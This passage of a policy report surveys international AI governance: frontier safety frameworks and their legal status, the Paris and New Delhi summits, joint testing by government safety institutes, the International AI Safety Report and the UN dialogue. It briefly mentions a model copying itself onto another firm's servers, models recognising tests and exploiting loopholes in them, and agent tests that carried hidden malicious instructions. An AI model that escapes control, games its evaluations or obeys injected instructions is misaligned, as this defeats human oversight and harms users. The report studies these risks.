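Legislators have since made some of the promises compulsory. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm). Developers can show they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories must send a framework to the EU's AI Office, set measurable thresholds, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on severity. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the code, xAI accepted only its safety and security chapter,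 and Meta declined. Mistral may therefore have given the AI Office a framework that the public has not seen.

California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including the thresholds they use. New York's RAISE Act also requires a framework with thresholds. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

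Much of clause II and part of clause VII are now legal duties in these places. Enforcement looks weaker. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write undemanding ones. Anthropic now has a compliance document that covers harms as small as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and an older voluntary policy that reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for far more extreme events.

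Governments can also intervene without using the commitments. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security and the department's powers over exports.

### Whether the watchdogs changed anything

The Future of Life Institute aims to create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies and that more than half of them now answer it. Five of nine did in 2026, but xAI, which had answered in every earlier round, did not. Answering a survey also doesn't show that a company has changed its policies, and Tegmark has an interest in the index appearing to work.

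Meta is the company most likely to have improved because of its grade. It published a fuller framework in April 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth. But the institute notes that Meta was one of five companies that published or updated frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Meta had as much reason to respond to the deadlines as to its grade, and no public record shows which mattered more.

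SaferAI had a clearer influence on G42, but it came from helping to draft the company's framework rather than from grading the company from outside.

The evidence against a large effect is stronger. Mistral and Z.ai have been publicly in default since February 2025. Z.ai told the institute in 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but still received an F for existential safety the following July. While watchdogs were grading them, the four companies at the top of the index weakened their promises to pause. They might have retreated further without the ratings, but there is no evidence in the record that the ratings stopped any company from making a change it wanted.

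Watchdogs have therefore mostly recorded what companies did. Without that record, a government could hardly know that four leading companies had loosened the same promise. Regulators in Brussels and California can also impose duties, which watchdogs cannot. So far, there is better evidence that companies revise their frameworks in response to regulators than in response to watchdogs' grades.

### No shared plan for a crisis

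Even if every company kept its promises, each would have planned only for its own models. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) treats this as the central problem. Companies have put most of their effort into preventing disasters and very little into deciding together what to do if prevention fails, although even prevention that works 99 per cent of the time will eventually fail.

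Suppose a model made by an American company copies itself onto servers that another firm runs in a different country, but does not improve itself further. The developer's framework may cover what the developer does with its own copy. Somebody also has to decide whether to shut down the servers, which governments to warn, and whether rivals should take similar models offline. Mengesha argues that the people involved would be discussing these questions for the first time, or without knowing how the others were likely to reason.

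The Seoul text mentions sharing confidential details with a company's home government but not with other countries that might be harmed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, although state laws now require such notification.

Mengesha explains the gap as a problem of incentives. Everyone benefits from being ready for a crisis, but the companies that slow down or keep staff in reserve bear the expense. Companies also gain from keeping their intentions vague, because this leaves them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Cooperation is harder still because AI developers do not agree on where the danger point lies. In experiments where groups had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster, cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the danger point lay.

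Other fields have partial solutions. International health rules require states to report outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency gives countries a common scale for describing nuclear incidents. For AI, Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write crisis scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act and what they would do. The registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Participants might gain easier access to public contracts, or post a bond that they lose if they fail to follow their plans.

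Some coordination exists today. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum said that members had done so, but it did not name the companies or say what they had shared. Such information would help in the example above, but it would not settle who acts first.

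Mengesha's registry would also need the right members. An American authority could perhaps require plans from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would have no power over Z.ai or DeepSeek. An arrangement that covered both countries' companies would need the American and Chinese governments to agree.

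## Paris and New Delhi: how the summits moved away from frontier risk

The third summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. At Seoul, companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and ministers had hoped to have proposals for thresholds of severe risk by then. The French hosts, however, gave most of the programme to other subjects.

### What Paris covered

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. In practice "action" meant adopting AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism more than a concern with managing risk. The programme had five themes, whose aims come from Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* and, for the last, from the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*:

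- **Public interest AI:** build open infrastructure that serves social, economic and environmental ends
- **Future of work:** promote uses of AI that raise productivity and well-being
- **Innovation and culture:** help AI developers work with other industries, especially the creative ones
- **Trust in AI:** strengthen ways of building trust, based on scientific consensus about safety and security
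- **Global AI governance:** make international governance effective and inclusive

Frontier risk fell under the theme of trust, which continued the discussions from Bletchley Park and Seoul. But before the summit, Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* described this theme as "no longer the central pillar".

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, endorsed the closing statement along with the European Union and the African Union Commission, so reports often count sixty signatories. The full text (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) lists six priorities, starting with wider access to AI and including jobs, sustainability and avoiding market concentration. The statement's practical results were a platform to support public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

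The Paris statement included only one short paragraph on safety. The signatories praised the first two summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation, and to continue work on transparency. Neither would help a government decide when a model is too dangerous to release. The signatories did not mention thresholds, biological weapons or loss of control, nor did they comment on the passing of the deadline that ministers had set in Seoul. Government testing institutes and the scientists writing the joint report continued their work, but the leaders in Paris gave them no new tasks.

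### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign

The United Kingdom's refusal was the more surprising of the two because it had founded the summit series. A spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". The minister Baroness Twycross repeated this explanation in a letter to a fellow peer that July. Twycross (2025) added that Britain had agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

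The complaint described the statement accurately. The statement covers only civil uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), and is vague about governance. It is less clear that these gaps were why Britain refused to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) noted earlier reports that Britain would stay out after American officials objected to the wording.

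A year later in New Delhi, Britain signed a text that was no clearer about global governance than the Paris statement and referred to security only in general terms. Weak content was therefore probably not Britain's only reason for refusing to sign in Paris. Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits, but two summits are too few to show that one government was following the other.

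The United States declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported. The best guide to them is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He said he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead, and he attacked excessive regulation. He also warned that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

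This only partly explains the refusal, because the French had already reduced safety to a paragraph. LBC mentions reported American objections to phrases such as "sustainable and inclusive AI", which ran through the whole statement, including its title. The signatories had also reaffirmed their support for a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, which the American government later criticised. Britain and the United States therefore probably refused for largely different reasons. Britain said it wanted more on security, while the United States seems to have wanted most of the other content cut back.

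### What New Delhi's declaration contains

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first held in a Global Majority country and was much larger than its predecessors. About 600,000 people attended over five days, including 22 heads of state or government, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). The organisers wanted to discuss how countries could use AI in farming, health, education and public services, and spent less time on how companies build the most capable models.

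The declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven themes. Each comes with at least one voluntary initiative.

| Theme | Initiative |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on wider access to the basic resources for AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses that others can copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
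| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging practical experience |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and a guide to resilient infrastructure |

The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" these initiatives, which obliges nobody to fund or use them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Singh and colleagues report that even the charter on access, which comes closest to what poorer countries wanted, had only 25 endorsements from countries and international organisations.

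Different accounts give different numbers of signatories because governments kept joining. When India released the declaration on 21 February, 86 countries and two organisations had signed, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported. The two organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total from 88 to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Indian ministry's current list has 90 countries and the same two organisations, so Colombia, which is missing from earlier lists, seems to have been the last to join. (Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.)

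This is the widest support any text in the summit series has had, and it includes Russia, which had signed none of the earlier ones. But the African Union Commission and seven countries that signed in Paris are not on the New Delhi list. The seven include Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies. China signed, but TIME reported that it was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

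### How the United States could sign

The United States also signed, a day after the head of its delegation had appeared to rule out doing so. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) contains the full speech. Space Daily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) noted at the time that the leaders' statement was still to come.

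American officials very probably knew by then what the declaration would contain. A draft dated 10 February, which appears in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final version almost word for word. The declaration gave Kratsios little to object to. He wanted AI governance to be "local" and warned countries against efforts that involved "a sacrifice of national self-determination". The declaration creates no authority over any country, promises to respect national sovereignty and leaves every initiative optional.

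Kratsios also welcomed the summits' move from safety to action and then to impact, but doubted that the change was "much more than cosmetic". He said other forums, particularly the United Nations dialogue on AI governance, still had "a general atmosphere of fear". In his view, a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He accepted that AI needs some rules if the public is to trust it, but Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out that he meant a national framework that the administration was working on with Congress.

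The United States signed again when the text no longer dealt with frontier risk, so its signature is weak evidence of renewed cooperation on that subject.

### What the companies promised in New Delhi

Companies also made new promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven companies that joined: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Singh and colleagues put the total at thirteen. None of the eleven is Chinese, although a Chinese company had signed in Seoul.

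In the first commitment, each company agreed to analyse how people use its AI systems and to publish anonymous, aggregated findings by the next summit. Governments could then see, for example, whether workers in a given occupation use AI to do more or are gradually handing their tasks over to it. At present, only the companies have most of this information.

Under the second, companies will improve how they test AI in different languages and cultures. They will work with governments and others on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages, with "flexibility" to choose their own methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

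This kind of testing is harder than it sounds. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of tests. Translating an English test does not solve the problem. Tuberculosis, for example, is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a health test translated from English may omit questions that Indian patients are likely to ask. Bhatia and colleagues credit years of work by researchers and campaigners for the commitment, but worry that it could become "a mere box-checking exercise" unless independent experts do some of the testing and companies publish the results.

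It is too early to say that any company has broken its commitments. The usage findings are not due until the Geneva summit in June 2027, and the testing commitment seems to have no deadline, so a failure to meet it will be hard to show. Some related work began at once. Anthropic announced during the summit that it would develop locally relevant tests with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels, such as the G7's Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework.

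Both promises are useful, but neither has much to do with frontier risk. A company could keep both without having the safety framework that companies promised in Seoul. TIME noted that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts to address AI risks.

### The four texts compared

Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in the four leaders' texts. The count is rough, because their figure of six for Paris is right only if it includes the word "safe", and one of the six is the name of the Bletchley Park summit. The trend is still clear, and the wording changed in the same direction.

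| Text | References to AI safety | Phrase that shows the approach | Task with a date for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 15 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 14 | safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" | Threshold proposals before Paris (in the ministers' separate statement) |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 6 | "risks of AI to information integrity" | None |
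| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 0 | "potential security aspects" | None |

The biggest change in substance came in Paris. The Paris statement left out the Bletchley Declaration's account of the danger and the detail that ministers had added in Seoul, and mainly acknowledged earlier work. The New Delhi statement dropped that acknowledgement and did not use the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". Its signatories agreed only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", without specifying whose security they meant or what it should be protected against.

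As the summits moved away from frontier risk, participation grew from 28 countries at Bletchley Park to 90 in New Delhi. Velasco and colleagues had warned of this trade-off before Paris. When signing requires nothing of governments, the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much they agree on.

### Abandonment or correction

Critics think the summits gave up their purpose. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported complaints that the New Delhi text was too generic to protect the public. Governments never withdrew the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm, but they stopped repeating it and did not build on it.

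Others see the move away from frontier risk as an overdue correction. A commentary from eTrade for all called Paris a success because it ended the summits' preoccupation with risk. In NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said of the New Delhi summit that it was good for the world not to view AI just as "a race between the U.S. and China".

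Singh and colleagues make the fullest case. Most countries will never build a frontier model, but many of them have overstretched hospitals, uneven schooling and farms exposed to climate shocks. Useful tools exist and often get stuck in small trials, because nobody records what it would take to copy them elsewhere. They give the example of Adalat AI's system for Indian courtrooms. It needs modest resources and suits countries with a similar legal tradition, and there are now trials in Africa. For a government in that position, a summit about thresholds for models built in California has little to offer. (Carnegie India advised the working group that produced the Global AI Impact Commons, so it is not a detached judge of the results.)

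This is a good argument for adding development to the agenda but a weaker one for dropping frontier risk, since the Seoul summit had room for both. People in the Global Majority would also suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, possibly more than others if their health systems are weaker. A model whose safeguards were tested mainly in English may behave differently in Tagalog, so the language testing that companies promised in New Delhi could improve safety as well as access, provided it covers safeguards and not just usefulness.

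Some observers thought safety did return at the New Delhi summit, though not in the declaration. In a Carnegie India essay, Tejas Bharadwaj points to the working group on "Safe and Trusted AI", which proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of tools for testing and deploying AI in the Global Majority. Bharadwaj takes this as a sign that India remained committed to the discussion. The Asia Group reports that fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere also launched a network for safety research suited to developing countries.

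The declaration's "Secure and Trusted AI" section includes a "Trusted AI Commons" that looks very much like the working group's proposal. If it is the same project, India kept the tools and changed only the wording, so New Delhi was less of a retreat than the word count suggests. But tools that help a hospital check a chatbot before using it do not settle the thresholds that ministers left open in Seoul.

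### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the government's two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" is back, but it applies to how people use AI. The published plans do not mention frontier models or thresholds. They leave room for such topics, since the organisers want a framework open enough to follow a fast-moving field, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Consultations called "Road to Geneva" will let governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss the agenda beforehand.

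In August 2026 the Swiss government put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of preparing the summit. Gianotti is a physicist who ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Bharadwaj had suggested a few months earlier that Switzerland might start talks on an institution like CERN to audit AI models independently, because most countries cannot afford to do so themselves. Gianotti would be well placed to lead such talks, but the government has not said it plans any.

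The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The existing budget and third-party contributions will cover this, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government has said that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results.

The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). With two future hosts lined up, the series has more of a schedule than it had after Seoul, but the meetings are getting further apart. The gap before Seoul was less than seven months, and the gap before Geneva will be sixteen.

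## The government safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

The government safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report came out of the early summits and have continued even though leaders lost interest in frontier risk. The institutes still test models and meet to compare methods. In February 2026, scientists published a second edition of the report, which governments had requested at Bletchley Park.

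### How the institutes formed a network

Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. According to Brookings, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France had their own by autumn 2024. By then the British and American institutes had also signed a memorandum on working together. The institutes can test a model if its developer lets them, but they are not regulators and cannot order anyone to withhold it from release.

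At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed a Statement of Intent to link their AI safety institutes in a network, which began work in November 2024. The UK AISI page *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The EU is represented by its AI Office, which has regulatory duties under the AI Act.

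### A joint test, step by step

The network has published three joint testing exercises, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The third dealt with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe how nine of the ten members ran it. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which went as follows:

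1. The testers collected 156 tasks, mostly from public test sets, and turned questions about how to do something harmful into orders to do it. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on frauds such as phishing and impersonation.
2. They wrote simulated tools for the agents, so that no real money or data could move.
3. The institutes translated the tasks and tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.
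4. Singapore ran two unnamed models as agents, a larger closed one and a smaller one with open weights, and recorded every step they took.
5. Two other AI models judged each record, and so did people who knew the language.

The criteria for passing depended on the task. If the user asked for something harmful, the agent had to refuse without starting the task. Some harmless tasks had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, which the agent had to ignore. Others were risky by accident, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password.

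The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the time on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. These poor results somewhat overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by using its tools incorrectly. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed for such reasons.

Models had done much better in the second exercise, in which they only had to answer prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human judges found 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

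### Where the testers disagreed

One AI judge disagreed with the human judges about the agents in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In one case, the agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a developer that relies on AI judges to grade tests could miss more failures in these languages than in English.

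People also could not always agree with each other on whether an agent acts unsafely when it sends personal data to a doctor without removing the name, or when it unblocks a website. In the second exercise, Canadian testers pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright violation in Canada, because the copyright had expired there. Governments would have to resolve many such questions before a shared pass mark meant the same thing everywhere.

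The cybersecurity part of the third exercise, led by Britain, produced more practical lessons. Testers gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles, normally ten times each, and changed one setting at a time. Most settings barely affected the results. One model reached its text limit in 81 per cent of its failures on the harder set, but doubling the limit barely improved its success rate. Five attempts at each puzzle gave results almost as reliable as ten, which is useful for an institute with a small budget. The software for the harder puzzles came from the American institute, even though the United States had stayed out of the exercise.

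These exercises do not amount to a safety check on the newest models. The second used Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone could already download. In the agent tests, the results for each language came from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points represented only about three tasks. Seah and colleagues say they aimed more to improve methods than to rate models.

The members also had unequal control over the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the roles of all ten institutes and found that the leaders of each exercise also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya wrote tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, and the people best able to notice bad scoring in Kiswahili had little control over how the scoring worked. Canada also has no documented role in running models, so the division does not simply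 follow national wealth. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

Adan and colleagues found no published exercise by the network after July 2025. Some members have continued in smaller groups. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by the South Korean and Singaporean institutes that followed up a problem from the third exercise. The institutes gave three agents 12 ordinary tasks, such as handling refunds, with no attacker involved. Each institute built its own test environment to see whether the environment affected the findings. No agent completed every task both correctly and safely. Agents often finished the task but opened records they did not need or sent information to the wrong people.

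### New names and a narrower purpose

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit, and shifted its focus towards crime and national security and away from bias. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the network of institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which took over as the network's coordinator, said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. All three names have dropped the word "safety", although Singapore and South Korea have kept it in the names of their institutes.

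The British institute's work seems to have changed less than its name. It led the cybersecurity tests after it was renamed and still provides staff for the International AI Safety Report. The network has changed more and has mainly produced guidance since December 2025. At a meeting in San Diego that month, members discussed principles for testing, and they later published eight points of agreement. They agreed, for instance, that testers should have a clear objective and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. These points are sensible but modest, and participants could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be.

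The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Drawing out full ability matters for frontier risk because a dangerous model can look harmless if testers give it poor instructions or too few tools. Members plan further guidance on agents. Their published points of agreement cover a good deal about how to measure a model but do not specify what result should stop its release.

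The United States remains a member. Its standards agency, NIST, which houses CAISI, announced the points of agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

### American testing agreements

While the network worked on guidance, the United States expanded its own access to frontier models. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. Developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testing such a version can show what a criminal could do after getting around the safeguards. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which it had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's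 priorities, according to MeriTalk.

CAISI's place in the government then became less certain. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST only a consultative role. The order does not directly mention testing, and it is unclear whether the scheme will connect with CAISI's work.

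The government has nevertheless used assessments to control releases. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because officials wanted time to assess its capabilities, and released it publicly on 9 July. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it. Unless American officials share it privately, other members of the network cannot compare their methods with it.

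### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. The British government commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026.

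More than 30 writers prepared the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, and they make no policy recommendations (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

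Brookings compares the International AI Safety Report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments approve the panel's summary line by line. Bengio's writers can work faster, and no government can delete a finding it dislikes. The disadvantage is that governments can nominate panel members without agreeing to anything in the text. Press releases describe the report as "backed" by more than 30 countries and organisations, but this means only that they took part.

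About 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies reviewed the 2026 edition. The civil society reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Mozilla Foundation, but the category is loose and also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. People from non-governmental networks also helped to write the report, which governments had requested. Malcolm Murray of the watchdog SaferAI led a chapter, and several other writers work at think tanks. The published edition does not show which comments the writers accepted, so it is unknown how much the reviewers changed.

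### Which governments took part

The 2025 edition drew on 100 experts and involved 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali (2025) in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. The US Department of Commerce was among the bodies it named. The 2026 panel had nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The countries included China and India but not the United States.

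Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the second edition, although American officials had commented on earlier drafts. They gave no public reason. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so it may have objected to international commitments in general more than to anything in the report.

### What the 2026 edition found

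The second International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks that arise from the most capable systems, while the summits were moving away from those risks. It left out topics such as bias, copyright and environmental effects, partly because a new United Nations scientific panel would cover a wider range of subjects.

The International AI Safety Report's main findings concern misuse and the limits of testing. Several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. Testing before release had also become less reliable, because models more often recognised tests or exploited loopholes in them. In the joint exercise, a few agents had remarked that they were in a simulation, a small sign of the same problem.

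In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe the choice governments face as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may already have happened. The report does not advise governments on which of these risks to take.

The report's annual editions also have trouble keeping up with AI progress. According to the 2026 edition, agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Current agents can complete much longer tasks. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl said they started publishing shorter Key Updates because of this speed. Two came out before the 2026 edition. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and models that change their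 behaviour during tests. The second, on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

### Why the technical work continued

Joint testing takes few resources. The third joint exercise listed about 70 contributors from nine members and relied largely on public test sets. Testing also restricts nobody, because a government can learn to test a model without promising to act on the result, whereas the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul would have limited what companies could release.

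Governments also need the methods themselves, because any government that buys or regulates AI has to know whether a test is reliable. Few institutes have staff who can check answers in both Telugu and Kiswahili. The network's new name may also have helped, since after Vance's speech in Paris the American government can more easily belong to a network for "measurement" than to one for "safety". No public document shows that members chose the name for this reason.

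But the political split also affected the technical work. The 2025 edition of the report included both the United States and China. In 2026 the United States did not back the report, although it belonged to the network. China had a nominee on the report's panel but was not a member of the network.

There is little evidence that either product has changed a government's decision. The American interventions over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are the clearest cases of a government restricting a model because of what it might be able to do. Both were national decisions, and no public record connects them to a joint test. Shared software and methods may have improved the assessments behind these decisions, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

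The report had a good opportunity to influence governments in New Delhi. It came out about two weeks before the summit, and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in a foreword that the summit would showcase it, but the New Delhi Declaration does not mention the report by name.

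## The United Nations dialogue and the groupings led by China and the United States

As the summits moved away from frontier risk, governments at the United Nations created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a yearly meeting where every country can discuss how to govern it. China and the United States have each gathered a group of countries around their own plans. The summits' shift away from frontier risk would matter less if one of these bodies or groups could take over the work.

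### How the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in 2023. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, mostly in the Global Majority, belonged to none. CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* reports that many of the countries that wanted a UN forum value it for its legitimacy, because only the UN lets every country help shape the rules.

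In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, governments promised to create a panel and a dialogue. The General Assembly created both in resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence on AI each year. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, according to a UN announcement carried by IT-Online. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

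The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The panel has to present its findings at every session.

Neither body can impose rules, and military uses of AI are outside their scope, as Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out. The military exclusion matters for frontier risk because the most worrying capabilities have both military and civilian uses. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help a hospital, a criminal or an army. The panel's mandate is also short, at three years, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

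### The first dialogue in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Either way, far more countries attended than had signed the New Delhi Declaration, though attending a meeting commits a government to even less than signing a declaration.

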